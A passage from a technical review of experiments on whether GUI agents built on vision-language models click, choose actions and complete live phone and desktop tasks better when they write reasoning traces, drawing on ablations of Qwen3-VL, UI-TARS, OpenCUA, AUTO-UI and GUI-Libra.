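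Thinking hurt GUI-Owl most when the prompt already contained the step instruction, and hardly at all when the prompt gave only the overall goal. This would make sense if reasoning is mostly a distraction when there is nothing left to decide. But MiMo-VL shows no such pattern, and Claude showed the opposite.

Some of the losses occur when the agent chooses a type of action, such as tapping or scrolling, before it has to locate anything. On GUI Odyssey, MiMo-VL-7B-SFT chose the right type on 78.4% of steps with thinking and 89.5% without it. These benchmarks have the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in AndroidControl, so some of the "wrong" types may have been reasonable alternatives, and an agent that thinks longer may differ more often from what the person in the recording did.

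Qu and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which comes in a "thinking" variant and an "instruct" variant that answers directly. The instruct variant had higher step accuracy in every comparison at both 4B and 8B. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it scored 59.4% at 4B and 60.4% at 8B, compared with 54.5% and 55.0% for the thinking variant. The gaps remained when the history included the models' own earlier reasoning.

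Sampling temperature could also account for part of the gap between the Qwen3-VL variants in a test that allows only one attempt per step. The recommended temperature is 1.0 for the thinking variant and 0.7 for the instruct variant, and a higher temperature makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often.

### Sampling one decision hundreds of times

To find out why thinking lowers step accuracy, Qu and colleagues took 3,438 steps from the five benchmarks and had three models attempt each step 512 times. The models were Qwen3-VL-8B, GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a later version of UI-TARS. For Qwen3-VL, they gave both variants the same sampling settings. For UI-TARS, they switched reasoning off by removing the thought field from the output format in the prompt, so the UI-TARS comparison directly tests the format.

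The team grouped the 512 actions into distinct decisions. Taps that landed close together counted as one decision, with a neighbourhood radius of 70 units on a screen scaled to 1,000 by 1,000. They then calculated two measures:

$$\text{diversity} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad \text{stability} = p_{\text{correct}}$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of attempts in which the model made decision *k*. Diversity is the entropy of these shares, and *e* raised to this entropy is the effective number of decisions the model chooses among. Stability is the share of attempts that match the correct decision, so its average over many steps is the expected step accuracy for a single attempt.

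For example, one step in Android's settings requires the agent to tap the words "Dark theme", not the switch beside them. If the agent tapped the words 480 times and the switch 32 times without thinking, stability would be 0.94 and the effective number of decisions would be 1.26. If thinking changed the counts to 384 and 128, stability would fall to 0.75 and the effective number would rise to 1.75.

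When thinking increased diversity and changed stability, it usually made the correct decision less common. For GUI-Owl-7B, diversity rose and stability changed on 570 steps. The correct decision became less common on 362 of them and more common on 208. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, it became less common on 832 steps and more common on 349. The radius used to group taps barely affected these results.

GUI-Owl's attempts at one step of a task called "Search for hotels in London" show how this happens. The search results are already on the screen. In one attempt, GUI-Owl writes in its thought that the search bar contains the right query and that the agent should press Enter. In another, a similar thought leads to a tap near the top of the screen. In a third, it writes that these are the results and that the agent should scroll down to see more hotels, which matches the recording. With the same screen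 and goal, small differences in the text lead to three different actions.

Qu and colleagues also fixed the thought and sampled only the action that followed. For most steps, nearly all the sampled actions then amounted to the same decision. So the thought strongly influences what the agent does, and much of the extra variety in its actions comes from the model writing different thoughts on different attempts.

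Thinking mostly helped on steps where the direct answer was usually wrong, and mostly hurt where it was already reliable. With one attempt per step, the losses outweighed the gains, but the thinking mode did better when a step counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right.

A small calculation shows how the order can reverse. It pairs the "Dark theme" step with a hypothetical harder one that the agent never gets right without thinking but gets right 10% of the time with it. The average success rate for one attempt across the two steps is 47% without thinking and 42.5% with it. The average chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 50% without thinking, because the agent still never gets the harder step right, and about 78% with it.

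Qu and colleagues suggest that this favours thinking in live use, where an agent has more room for error. But allowing eight attempts overstates that room, because a live agent doesn't know which of its eight ideas is right, and a wrong tap changes the screen. The agent can often go back and try something else, so its room for error is somewhere between one attempt and eight.

### Clicks and live tasks in Qwen3-VL

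Alibaba's own tests of the Qwen3-VL variants include both localisation and live tasks. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for six model sizes, shown here in per cent with the thinking variant first and the instruct variant second. (The two sizes with an "A" use only some of their parameters for each token.)

| Size | ScreenSpot-Pro | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 32.2 / 48.5 | 46.1 / 36.4 | 19.0 / 17.0 |
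| 4B | 49.2 / 59.5 | 52.0 / 45.3 | 31.4 / 26.2 |
| 8B | 46.6 / 54.6 | 50.0 / 47.6 | 33.9 / 33.9 |
| 30B-A3B | 57.3 / 60.5 | 55.0 / 54.3 | 30.6 / 30.3 |
| 32B | 57.1 / 57.9 | 63.7 / 57.3 | 41.0 / 32.6 |
| 235B-A22B | 61.8 / 62.0 | 62.0 / 63.7 | 38.1 / 31.6 |

The instruct variant is better than the thinking variant at finding small targets on ScreenSpot-Pro at every size, by 16.3 points at 2B but only 0.2 points at the largest size. The thinking variant usually does better on live tasks, scoring higher on AndroidWorld at five of the six sizes and on OSWorld at every size except 8B, where the two tie. At 2B, the thinking model completes more tasks even though it finds far fewer targets.

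At 4B, the instruct variant beat the thinking variant by almost five points in offline step accuracy but trails it by 6.7 points on AndroidWorld. A developer who relied on the offline scores would pick the variant that finishes fewer tasks. Some gaps are small (the 2.4 points at 8B are about three AndroidWorld tasks), but the direction is fairly consistent.

Writing the trace may not have caused the better live results, because Alibaba trained the two variants on different examples. The thinking variant learned from worked reasoning and the other from standard answers. The image-based reasoning examples emphasised science and agent tasks, and the team favoured problems that earlier models had found difficult. The thinking variant may therefore have learned more about carrying out long tasks, whether or not writing a trace at each step helps.

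### A 2026 model with a true switch

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B provides a cleaner test of localisation. The model normally switches reasoning on or off itself, but a user can force either mode with a special marker. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gives its ScreenSpot-v2 accuracy as 88.2% by default, 88.3% with reasoning forced off and 88.1% with it forced on. The two forced modes differ by only two or three items.

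Forcing the model to reason does improve its accuracy on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, from 43.8% to 53.1%. So this model gains a lot from reasoning in mathematics but nothing in localisation, where its accuracy is at a level that would easily show a gain or a loss.

Phi-4's training may partly explain this result. About 20% of the training examples contained reasoning, mainly in subjects such as maths and science, while the examples for locating elements gave the answer directly, without reasoning first. The result shows that extra text doesn't always harm localisation, although it did for Gemini in 2025, but a model trained to reason about positions might behave differently. The report has no matched scores on live tasks, so this comparison can't show whether the trace explains Qwen3-VL's better results there.

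Aneja and colleagues also ran other developers' models on ScreenSpot-v2, and their results show that comparisons between separately trained variants can be erratic. With the same limit on output length, the thinking variant of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.3% and the instruct variant 91.5%. At 32B the order reversed, with the thinking variant scoring 83.1% and the instruct variant 93.7%. Allowing the 32B thinking model about ten times as many tokens made no difference. A drop that large is strange, because Alibaba found a gap of less than one point between the same two variants on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro. A problem with the prompt or the answer format seems at least as likely to explain the drop as a real loss of skill.

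### What the extra text costs

Thinking also makes an agent slower and more expensive. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it made Claude's output 3.11 to 14.78 times as long, depending on the benchmark and the prompt. On ScreenSpot, the average rose from 37.6 to 238.5 tokens per item. Part of that increase came from a summary of its reasoning that Claude added to the answer after it finished thinking.

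In one system that Bai and colleagues describe, switching from a fast mode to a slow one raises processing time from 2.6 to 5.4 seconds. They also cite a study of desktop agents in which reflection, meaning the agent's review of its own progress, took 76–96% of the time per task.

Some developers therefore have the agent reason only when it seems necessary. Bai and colleagues describe one agent that cuts unnecessary reasoning tokens by 40% this way, and another that reduces the overhead of reflection to 10% by reflecting only on demand. The repeated-sampling results support this approach, since thinking helped mainly on steps where the direct answer was unreliable. But an agent in use has no direct way to identify those steps. It could sample several direct answers and think only if they disagree. Eight actions of 15 tokens each come to 120 tokens, about half of what Claude wrote per item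 on ScreenSpot with thinking on. However, this check would miss steps where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

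## Supervised training with parts of the trace removed

A model trained with a trace before each action may do badly without one simply because the format is unfamiliar. Developers can avoid this by training several copies of a model on the same recordings, each with different fields, and testing each copy in the format it was trained on. This comparison, called an ablation, can also separate the effects of the thought, the action description and the observation. In the most detailed ablation, from 2024, nearly all of the main gain came from text that the agent didn't write.

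### Three prompts for large models

Before training anything, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Chain-of-Action-Thought format, tried it as a prompt on three large models of the time. The test used 50 recorded phone tasks. Every element on the screen had a numbered tag, so the models didn't need to produce coordinates. The three prompts contained different information:

- The chain-of-action prompt had the screenshot, the user's request and the earlier actions.
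- The chain-of-thought prompt had only the screenshot and the request.
- For Chain-of-Action-Thought, the model first described the screen. The prompt then combined that description with the screenshot, the request, the earlier actions and their results.

GPT-4V's step accuracy was 62.8% with the first prompt, 64.1% with the second and 73.5% with the third. But the third prompt includes a history that the second lacks, so the nine-point gap between them doesn't measure the value of reasoning alone. The paper's appendix gives a lower figure, 71.5%, for Chain-of-Action-Thought on the tagged screens. In the same appendix, Gemini scored slightly higher with chain-of-action (54.5%) than with Chain-of-Action-Thought (53.3%).

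The appendix breaks GPT-4V's results down by type of action. The step counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Correct action | Steps | Chain-of-action | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-Action-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 278 | 86.7% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| Type text | 47 | 14.9% | 21.3% | 57.4% |
| Stop | 49 | 4.1% | 10.2% | 34.7% |
| Scroll | 38 | 44.7% | 39.5% | 42.1% |
| Press a system button | 23 | 26.1% | 39.1% | 43.5% |

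GPT-4V got 38 more steps right with Chain-of-Action-Thought than with chain-of-action, and 35 of those steps were typing or stopping. Its click score was the same with both prompts. Typing at the right moment depends on whether a search box is already active, and stopping depends on whether the task is finished. The extra text seems to have helped GPT-4V track its progress, but the model was no better at picking the right element.

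### Ten versions of a small model

Zhang and colleagues then trained ten versions of AUTO-UI, a phone agent with about a billion parameters, and tested them on 4,724 recorded screens. AUTO-UI shrinks each screenshot to 224 by 224 pixels, so it has only a coarse view of the screen.

Some versions received a screen description or the result of the previous action as extra input. GPT-4V had written both, for the test screens as well as the training screens. Other versions learned to write the thought (the "action think" field), an action description, or both, and had to write these themselves during the test. The table gives step accuracy in per cent. It omits results for system button presses, where accuracy varied only between 46.7% and 57.7%.

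| Text supplied to AUTO-UI | Text written by AUTO-UI | Scroll | Click | Type | Stop | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 74.9 | 12.7 | 67.8 | 60.1 | 34.5 |
| Screen description | None | 87.9 | 20.2 | 64.2 | 49.8 | 39.3 |
| Previous result | None | 78.5 | 29.4 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 48.4 |
| Both | None | 80.5 | 26.0 | 62.4 | 57.1 | 42.4 |
| None | Thought | 80.9 | 13.2 | 78.6 | 25.0 | 32.7 |
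| None | Action description | 57.7 | 17.5 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 35.2 |
| None | Both | 27.6 | 28.9 | 76.6 | 42.7 | 36.9 |
| Screen description | Both | 31.3 | 33.2 | 61.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| Previous result | Both | 61.4 | 32.2 | 81.4 | 74.4 | 47.7 |
| Both | Both | 32.5 | 33.0 | 59.2 | 34.3 | 37.4 |

Writing a thought and an action description raised click accuracy from 12.7% to 28.9% but cut scroll accuracy from 74.9% to 27.6%, so overall accuracy rose by only about 2.5 points.

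The two changes overlap, because this version of AUTO-UI clicks much more often. It clicked on 75.1% of the steps that called for a click, up from 44.4%. The share of those clicks in the right place rose from 29% to 38%. If that share had stayed at 29%, the extra clicking alone would have raised click accuracy to about 21.5%. So slightly over half of the improvement came from clicking more often, and the rest from clicking in better places.

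The better placement is some evidence that written text can help a model position its clicks, although it may also reflect a better choice of element. The thought alone barely changed click accuracy, and the action description alone raised it to 17.5%. The large gain came only when AUTO-UI wrote both. GPT-4V wrote the action descriptions used for training, with instructions to identify the element and say where it was on the screen, so AUTO-UI had examples that described a rough position in words before giving coordinates.

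Adding the result of the previous action had a much larger effect. It raised the total from 34.5% to 48.4%, the highest score of any version, and improved every type of action. Without that result, AUTO-UI's history is a list of action types and coordinates, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model had difficulty tracking its progress from such a list. Apart from clicking, stopping improved the most, from 60.1% to 79.2%.

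Once AUTO-UI had this text, writing its own thought and action description no longer helped overall. Click accuracy rose from 29.4% to 32.2%, but scrolling and stopping got worse, and the total fell to 47.7%. Zhang and colleagues present this version as AUTO-UI with Chain-of-Action-Thought. It scores 13.2 points higher than plain AUTO-UI, a slightly smaller gain than from the supplied results alone.

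### Help from annotations

GPT-4V had the correct action when it wrote each action result, and it was also prompted to explain why the action helped with the user's request. In the dark theme task, the result of tapping Display might be, "By doing so, the Display page opens, which contains the dark theme settings." This confirms that the last step worked and gives a strong clue about what to look for, though it doesn't reveal where to tap next.

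In practice, an agent would have to write this note itself, possibly after a wrong action. None of the ten versions does this, so the ablation does not measure how much of the 13.9-point gain from supplied results would remain in practice. Text that AUTO-UI generated itself raised the plain version's score by about 2.5 points and lowered the score of the version that already had the results by 0.7 points.

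Zhang and colleagues also claim that AUTO-UI with Chain-of-Action-Thought performs about as well as CogAgent, an agent with 18 billion parameters. CogAgent scored 44.5% on the same screens, but it did not receive the results supplied to AUTO-UI.

In a separate test, the team gave CogAgent the annotated thought for each step, without further training. Its step accuracy rose from 44.5% to 53.3% and its click accuracy from 51.5% to 66.2%, but its typing accuracy fell from 34.0% to 21.8%.

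The prompt therefore contained GPT-4V's advice about the current step, which annotators had already checked against the correct action. The whole 8.8-point gain could depend on this advice. The test measures how well CogAgent can follow a good thought, and even with one, it missed about a third of the clicks.

### Training with and without a thought

Ferret-UI Lite provides a better test because the agent writes all its own text and works in running software. Yang and colleagues trained versions of this 3B-parameter agent for the same number of steps and averaged each version's AndroidWorld score over five runs.

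| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Recordings without traces | 13.7% |
| Recordings with a short trace | 15.8% |
| Recordings with a long trace | 19.6% |

The short trace is only a plan, much like an action description, while the long one adds a thought and a reflection. The long-trace version completed about seven more of the 116 tasks than the version without traces.

This is good evidence that training a small agent on thoughts can improve task success. It doesn't show whether the agent tapped more accurately or made better decisions. GPT-4o wrote the traces, so they may also have taught the agent facts about apps that it could have used without writing anything. To test this, the team would have needed to run the long-trace version without letting it write a trace. Adding 17,000 synthetic recordings helped about as much as the traces did, raising the score from 19.6% to 25.2%.

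Xu and colleagues likewise found that training on the inner monologue substantially improved Aguvis. The inner monologue combines several fields, so we can't tell from the overall benefit which of them are responsible.

OpenCUA reports a much larger gap of 14 points, but the traces can't account for all of it. A model trained on 27,000 recordings without traces completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks, while one trained with the full recipe on the same number of recordings completed 18.5%. The full recipe also changed how the agent received its history and what other data went into training. Wang and colleagues found that earlier screenshots and general text data each helped.

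In a narrower experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 17,000 recordings with either short traces in the style of Aguvis or longer ones that included reflection on earlier steps. The longer traces raised success on OSWorld from 11.5% to 15.3%, a gain of about 14 of its 369 tasks.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent became better at correcting its own mistakes, which is plausible because their traces contain many examples of self-correction. But the reflector also keeps faulty steps out of training, so some of the gain may come from cleaner data, which would also help an agent that writes no trace.

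None of these experiments with Ferret-UI Lite or OpenCUA measured localisation separately for each kind of trace. Other OpenCUA results show that localisation scores may be a poor guide to task success. The OpenCUA model based on Qwen2-VL-7B finds 23.7% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model without OpenCUA's training, finds 39.4%. Yet the smaller model completes 23.0% of OSWorld tasks and the larger one under 4%. The two models differ in much more than their traces, but the comparison shows that task success can improve without better localisation.

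### Learning from a trace and writing one

Learning to produce a trace may improve the model during training, and having the trace in the text may improve the next action during use. OpenCUA's other ablations help separate these two effects, because the model learned all three output formats: L1 (no trace), L2 (a thought) and L3 (an observation and a thought).

The model trained on a mixture of all three completed 18.5% of OSWorld tasks when it wrote L2 output, compared with 13.1% for a model trained for the same number of steps on L2 alone. Both wrote a thought before each action during the test, so the difference of about 20 tasks must come from training.

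One possible reason is that L1 examples increase the action's share of the training tokens. The mixture included both L1 and L3, so the experiment can't show which addition helped.

The team then took the model trained on the mixture and changed only what it wrote during the test, with a limit of 15 steps per task:

| Output during the test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| L1: action description and command | 16.9% |
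| L2: with a thought | 18.5% |
| L3: with an observation and a thought | 17.6% |

L1 and L2 differ by about six tasks, which is too small a difference to rely on. In another test with the same step limit but slightly random sampling, the same model also scored 16.9%, this time with its usual L2 output. Wang and colleagues found that results could vary even without random sampling, because a detail as small as the system date could change the agent's actions.

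The difference is larger across the two ablations. The model trained on the mixture completed 16.9% of the tasks without writing any thoughts, while the model trained only on L2 completed 13.1% when it did write them. In this case, the training data mattered more than whether the agent wrote its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues note that the Aguvis and UI-TARS teams had found L1 better than L2 at test time. Wang's group attributes its own result to better thoughts, with more planning and reflection. For UI-TARS, though, whether L1 or L2 did better depended on the test.

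The UI-TARS team trained the agent on recordings with and without thoughts, then used the prompt to switch thoughts on or off. On three offline benchmarks with related training data (Multimodal-Mind2Web, AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey), the 7B model did slightly worse with thoughts than without them when it gave one answer per step. The team explains that a thought may refer to objects that aren't on the screen or draw a wrong conclusion, and the agent then acts on the error.

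With 16 or 64 candidate answers per step, the agent did clearly better with thoughts than without them. Qu and colleagues saw the same reversal in their repeated-sampling tests.

UI-TARS had no training data for AndroidWorld. On that benchmark, thoughts helped significantly even when the model gave only one answer per step. The team tested the 7B and 72B models and concluded that reasoning helps an agent handle unfamiliar tasks.

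That may be right, but the three familiar benchmarks are also offline, while the unfamiliar one, AndroidWorld, is live. Live testing could make thoughts look more useful on AndroidWorld even if its apps were familiar. Tests on unfamiliar offline tasks, or on live tasks in familiar apps, would help separate the two explanations.

The live results also remove much of the apparent conflict between UI-TARS and OpenCUA. Both agents did better with a thought on live tasks, although OpenCUA's difference was small. UI-TARS did better without thoughts only in offline tests with a single answer.

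### The case for a written observation

The evidence for writing a separate observation is weaker than that for writing a thought. A benefit should have been easy to show with AUTO-UI, because a much stronger model wrote the screen descriptions, AUTO-UI did not have to generate them, and they included information that could easily be lost in its low-resolution view of the screen.

Four pairs of AUTO-UI versions differ only in whether they received the screen description. Adding it improved click accuracy in three of the pairs, which suggests that a good description can help an agent find or choose an element. But accuracy on typing and stopping fell in all four. Total accuracy rose in the two pairs without the previous action's result and fell in the two pairs with it. In the fullest setup, where AUTO-UI also wrote a thought and an action description, total accuracy fell from 47.7% to 37.4%.

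Zhang and colleagues call this drop minor and attribute it to the low resolution of AUTO-UI's image encoder, which they think kept the model from using the descriptions properly. But a ten-point loss is not minor, and their explanation is hard to accept. The descriptions reach the model as text, which should be more useful when the image encoder captures less detail.

The content of the descriptions may be a better explanation. GPT-4V wrote them without knowing the user's request, so it couldn't tell which details to leave out. A short note about the previous action's result is probably more useful for deciding whether to type or stop, and a long list of icons and menus could distract a small model from that note.

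In OpenCUA's L3 format, the agent sees the goal and writes its own observation. Adding this observation to the thought lowered task success from 18.5% to 17.6%, or about three tasks. That difference is too small to show that observations do harm, but it shows no benefit either.

Wang and colleagues prefer L2 partly because, in individual runs, the agent's descriptions tended to include many elements unrelated to the task or the next action, which they think may mislead the agent. On the Display page, for example, an observation might list brightness, screen timeout and font size, when only the dark theme row and the note beneath it matter. A thought can mention that row and note without describing everything else.

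An observation would still be worth writing if it made the agent notice something it would otherwise overlook, such as an error message at the edge of the screen, but none of these ablations tests such cases separately. They also do not show that an agent needs an observation to benefit from a trace. Ferret-UI Lite's traces have no field for describing the screen, and UI-TARS writes only a thought and an action, yet both completed more live tasks with their traces than without them.

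Observations may be more useful in training than in the agent's output. L3 examples were part of the mixture that beat L2 alone, and learning to describe screens could improve an agent's perception even if it never writes descriptions in use. Comparing a model trained on L1 and L2 with one trained on all three formats would test this directly. Wang and colleagues moved towards shorter traces in the later training of their 72B model, keeping the most useful information, especially the reflection on earlier steps.

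## A controlled study of long traces, click accuracy and live tasks

*GUI-Libra*, from February 2026, tests the same small models on localisation, step accuracy and task success, unlike the ablations of Ferret-UI Lite and OpenCUA. After supervised training, these models clicked less accurately when they wrote a trace first. Reinforcement learning closed that gap, and the models completed more live phone tasks when they wrote traces.

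Most of the comparisons start from the 3B- or 7B-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The team trained it on 81,000 recorded steps whose traces average 210 tokens, then applied reinforcement learning. GUI-Libra-3B and GUI-Libra-7B are the models after both stages.

### Longer outputs and worse clicks

The team first fine-tuned the 3B and 7B models on full examples, including the traces. They then tested the fine-tuned and original models on ScreenSpot-v2, prompting them to reason before giving a position. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0 to get outputs of varied lengths, sorted the outputs by length into bins 30 tokens wide, and ignored bins with fewer than 20 outputs.

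Accuracy fell as outputs got longer in both the original and fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models also wrote far more long outputs, many of them over 250 tokens, and those had especially poor accuracy.

This doesn't prove that the extra text caused the misses, because a model may write more when it has trouble finding the element. An unlabelled icon in a crowded toolbar might take ten sentences where a button labelled "Save" needs one, and the icon would be harder to hit anyway. Comparing short and long outputs for the same item would remove this problem, but the bins pool all the items.

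*GUI-Perturbed* (2026), which tests how localisation models cope with altered screens, gives some independent support for a real effect. It found that reasoning can mislead a model on direct instructions that the model would have handled correctly without reasoning.

### Three ways to train on the same steps

A stronger test changes the training and keeps the test items fixed. The team trained three copies of the 3B model on their dataset:

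- The first learned the full output, with the trace followed by the answer block.
- The second learned only the answer block, which contains the action description, the action and its coordinates.
- The third learned only to give coordinates for a described element.

The coordinates-only copy became slightly better at localisation than the original model, and the answer-only copy slightly worse. The copy trained on full outputs became much worse.

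The coordinates-only copy had an advantage because its training task was almost the same as ScreenSpot-v2's. The other two copies are fairer to compare, since both learned to choose an action from a user's goal and only one was trained with traces. The answer-only copy lost little accuracy, so most of the other copy's loss must come from the traces rather than from training on multi-step tasks in general.

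But the full-output copy both learned from traces and wrote one before each click in the test, and either could have hurt its accuracy.

### How much of the loss belongs to the coordinates

The team's explanation is that a long trace leaves the coordinates only a small share of the training loss. Suppose an example has 210 trace tokens, 40 tokens for the words of the action and 10 for the coordinates. The coordinates then account for 10/260 of the loss, or 3.8%, compared with 10/50, or 20%, without the trace.

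*Action-aware supervised fine-tuning*, the team's remedy, has two parts. One is to train on every step twice, once with its trace and once with only the answer block. The other is to give the action and the coordinates more weight. With *x* for the instruction, history and screenshot, *z* for the trace, *a* for the words of the action and *c* for its coordinates, the loss is the average over all examples of

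$$L = -\,\frac{\log p(z \mid x) + \alpha_a \log p(a \mid x, z) + \alpha_c \log p(c \mid x, z, a)}{|z| + \alpha_a |a| + \alpha_c |c|}$$

The bars in the denominator stand for numbers of tokens. If both weights are 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning. If both are very large, the trace hardly matters, and if only the coordinate weight is very large, the model learns little except where to click. The team's usual setting is 2 for the action and 4 for the coordinates. For the example above, the shares work out as follows:

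| Training example | Trace | Action words | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With trace, equal weights | 80.8% | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| With trace, weights of 2 and 4 | 63.6% | 24.2% | 12.1% |
| No trace, equal weights | – | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| No trace, weights of 2 and 4 | – | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Dividing by the total weight makes a short example count as much as a long one. The coordinates therefore account for about 23% of the loss on average in an even mixture of the two weighted kinds of example, six times their original share.

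These shares are only a rough guide to what the model learns. A token that the model already predicts well adds almost nothing to the loss, and much of a trace is predictable prose. The coordinates' influence is therefore probably greater than 3.8%, even in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Localisation after each stage

The training mixes examples with and without a trace, so a prompt can switch the trace on or off in the same model. The table gives localisation accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 in per cent.

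| Training | 3B, no trace | 3B, trace | 7B, no trace | 7B, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, traces only | – | 73.4 | – | 79.0 |
| Supervised, mixed examples | 79.4 | 73.8 | 85.6 | 81.4 |
| Supervised, mixed and reweighted | 81.0 | 76.2 | 86.8 | 83.4 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 83.2 | 83.4 | 88.5 | 89.3 |

The small share of the loss seems to explain only part of the problem. If it explained everything, adding direct-action examples should also have improved clicks made after a trace, since both modes use the same weights. Those clicks improved by 2.4 points at 7B but only from 73.4% to 73.8% at 3B. Reweighting then added 2.4 points at 3B and 2.0 at 7B. After both remedies, clicks made after a trace were still less accurate than direct clicks, by 4.8 points at 3B and 3.4 at 7B. With about 1,270 test items, the 3B gap is roughly three times its standard error, too large to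 attribute to chance.

The remaining gap mostly disappeared with reinforcement learning. For this stage the team chose 40,000 steps, with fewer opening screens and fewer phone tasks than in the full set, because those dominated the recordings. At each step the model samples eight outputs, each with a trace, and a program scores them:

$$r = 0.1\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.9\, (r_{\text{type}} \times r_{\text{text}} \times r_{\text{point}})$$

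The format score is 1 if the program can read the output. The other three are 1 if, respectively, the type of action is right, any typed text is close enough to the recorded text, and the click lands inside the right element's box. Because the program multiplies them, one mistake makes the action score zero. The examples all come from multi-step tasks, and none is limited to finding an element.

A long trace no longer dilutes the training signal in this stage, because the reward depends on the action at the end. If a trace tends to lead to a click outside the box, training makes both the trace and the click less likely. This plausibly explains the improvement, though the team didn't test it separately. The model practised clicking only after writing a trace, which should favour clicks made with a trace, but its clicks without one improved too.

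After reinforcement learning, GUI-Libra-3B scored 0.2 points higher with traces than without, and GUI-Libra-7B scored 0.8 points higher, differences of about three and ten items. Neither difference is large enough to rely on. Training can therefore remove the harm that long traces do to localisation, but these results don't show that traces make clicks more accurate.

The outputs "without reasoning" still include the short action description from the answer block. For GUI-Libra-3B, they average 59 tokens, compared with 206 for outputs with reasoning. For GUI-Libra-7B, the averages are 124 and 176, so its two modes are not very different. Before reinforcement learning, the 7B model's outputs without reasoning averaged 76 tokens, so the finished model may still write some reasoning when the prompt tells it not to. The table has no results for a model that outputs only coordinates.

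### Results on live phone tasks

To find out whether traces help an agent finish tasks, the team tested the 3B model on AndroidWorld. They used 115 of its 116 tasks, because one wouldn't start, and allowed 20 steps per task. A task counted as a success only if the phone ended up in the right state and the agent declared that it had finished. The team removed a module that writes a summary after each step, so that the result would depend on the model alone.

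The study compared three versions of the model at each stage of training: one that wrote traces, one that was trained on traces but didn't write them during testing, and one that was trained without traces. The table gives the results in per cent. The two offline benchmarks are cleaned-up versions of Multimodal-Mind2Web and AndroidControl, scored on a single attempt per step.

| Version of the 3B model | Mind2Web | AndroidControl, overall goal | AndroidControl, step instruction | AndroidWorld |
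|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, writes traces | 32.0 | 44.5 | 75.4 | 13.0 |
| Supervised, traces dropped in the test | 37.1 | 42.7 | 75.6 | 8.7 |
| Supervised, never trained on traces | 35.2 | 40.2 | 71.4 | 5.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, writes traces | 42.7 | 55.8 | 89.5 | 25.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, traces dropped in the test | 42.5 | 52.0 | 88.2 | 18.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, never trained on traces | 43.4 | 48.7 | 85.2 | 12.2 |

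After reinforcement learning, the model trained on traces finished about 29 tasks when it wrote traces and 21 when it acted directly. The version trained without traces finished 14.

With only 115 tasks, these numbers are uncertain. The 95% intervals run from about 18% to 34% for the first version, 12% to 26% for the second and 7% to 19% for the third. The difference between 29 and 14 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance (its interval is about 3 to 23 points), but the difference between 29 and 21 could be (about −4 to +18 points). These calculations treat each version's results as independent. Because all the versions attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison could narrow the intervals for the differences.

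They also leave out the variation between training runs. The team trained the trace-writing model with four values of one setting, and the resulting models finished between 23 and 29 tasks. The 29 is the best of those four results, while the version without traces was trained with only one value. But even the weakest of the four finished nine more tasks than the version that had never seen a trace.

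The supervised models ranked in the same order, at about 15, 10 and 6 tasks. This makes chance a less likely explanation, and the direction matches Claude's gain on AndroidWorld with thinking mode on. But all six results come from one small model on one live benchmark. The team also tested their agents on live websites but didn't repeat the comparison there.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that about half of the 15-task gain comes from training on traces and half from writing them. This split is rough because the model always wrote a trace during reinforcement learning, so dropping the trace also puts it in a mode it had less training in.

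### Better choices with the same aim

GUI-Libra-3B's localisation accuracy was almost the same with a trace (83.4%) as without one (83.2%), yet it finished 29 live tasks with traces and 21 without. If that difference is real, better localisation is unlikely to be the cause. The supervised model's results also suggest this. With traces, its localisation accuracy was 4.8 points lower, but it finished 15 tasks instead of 10.

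The AndroidControl results also separate choosing an action from locating its target. The team tested GUI-Libra-3B twice on 398 recorded steps, first with only the user's overall goal and then with an instruction for the current step as well. On steps that needed a position, the model picked the right element 68.2% of the time with the goal alone and 89.2% with the step instruction, which eliminated about two thirds of its misses. Most of those misses came from choosing the wrong action rather than mislocating the target, although some may have been valid alternatives to the recorded action.

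A trace could also help an agent notice that it has finished. AndroidWorld gives no credit for a completed task if the agent keeps going until it runs out of steps, so an agent that improved only at stopping would still score higher. The study doesn't report how many runs failed this way.

### Why recorded steps and live tasks disagree

On the Mind2Web benchmark, the supervised model scored about five points higher without its traces. After reinforcement learning, the three versions scored within a point of one another. These scores alone would have given a developer no reason to keep the traces.

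Part of this disagreement may come from the difference between websites and phones rather than between offline and live tests. Only around 15% of the supervised training steps came from the web, and AndroidWorld is a phone benchmark. The scores on AndroidControl, which also uses phones, agree better with the live results. With only the overall goal in the prompt, the model that had never seen a trace scored 48.7% on AndroidControl after reinforcement learning, compared with 55.8% for the model that wrote traces.

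Even there, a gain of seven points offline goes with a doubling of live task success. Compounding errors help explain the difference. If an agent must get all eight steps of a task right, it finishes 17% of the time at 80% reliability per step, and 30% at 86%. *UItron* (2025), a report on another GUI agent, describes the same effect in offline tests, where small differences in step accuracy went with much larger differences in whole-task success.

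A live agent can also go back after opening the wrong page. A trace that mentions the mistake might help it do so, but offline scores would not measure that benefit.

### Several right answers, one with credit

The other cause of disagreement is that an offline test gives credit only for the recorded action. In the dark theme task, searching the settings for "schedule" might work just as well as tapping the words, but it would count as wrong. The team calls this *partial verifiability*. If *A*\*(*s*) is the set of valid actions on screen *s*, and ã(*s*) is the recorded one, the score is

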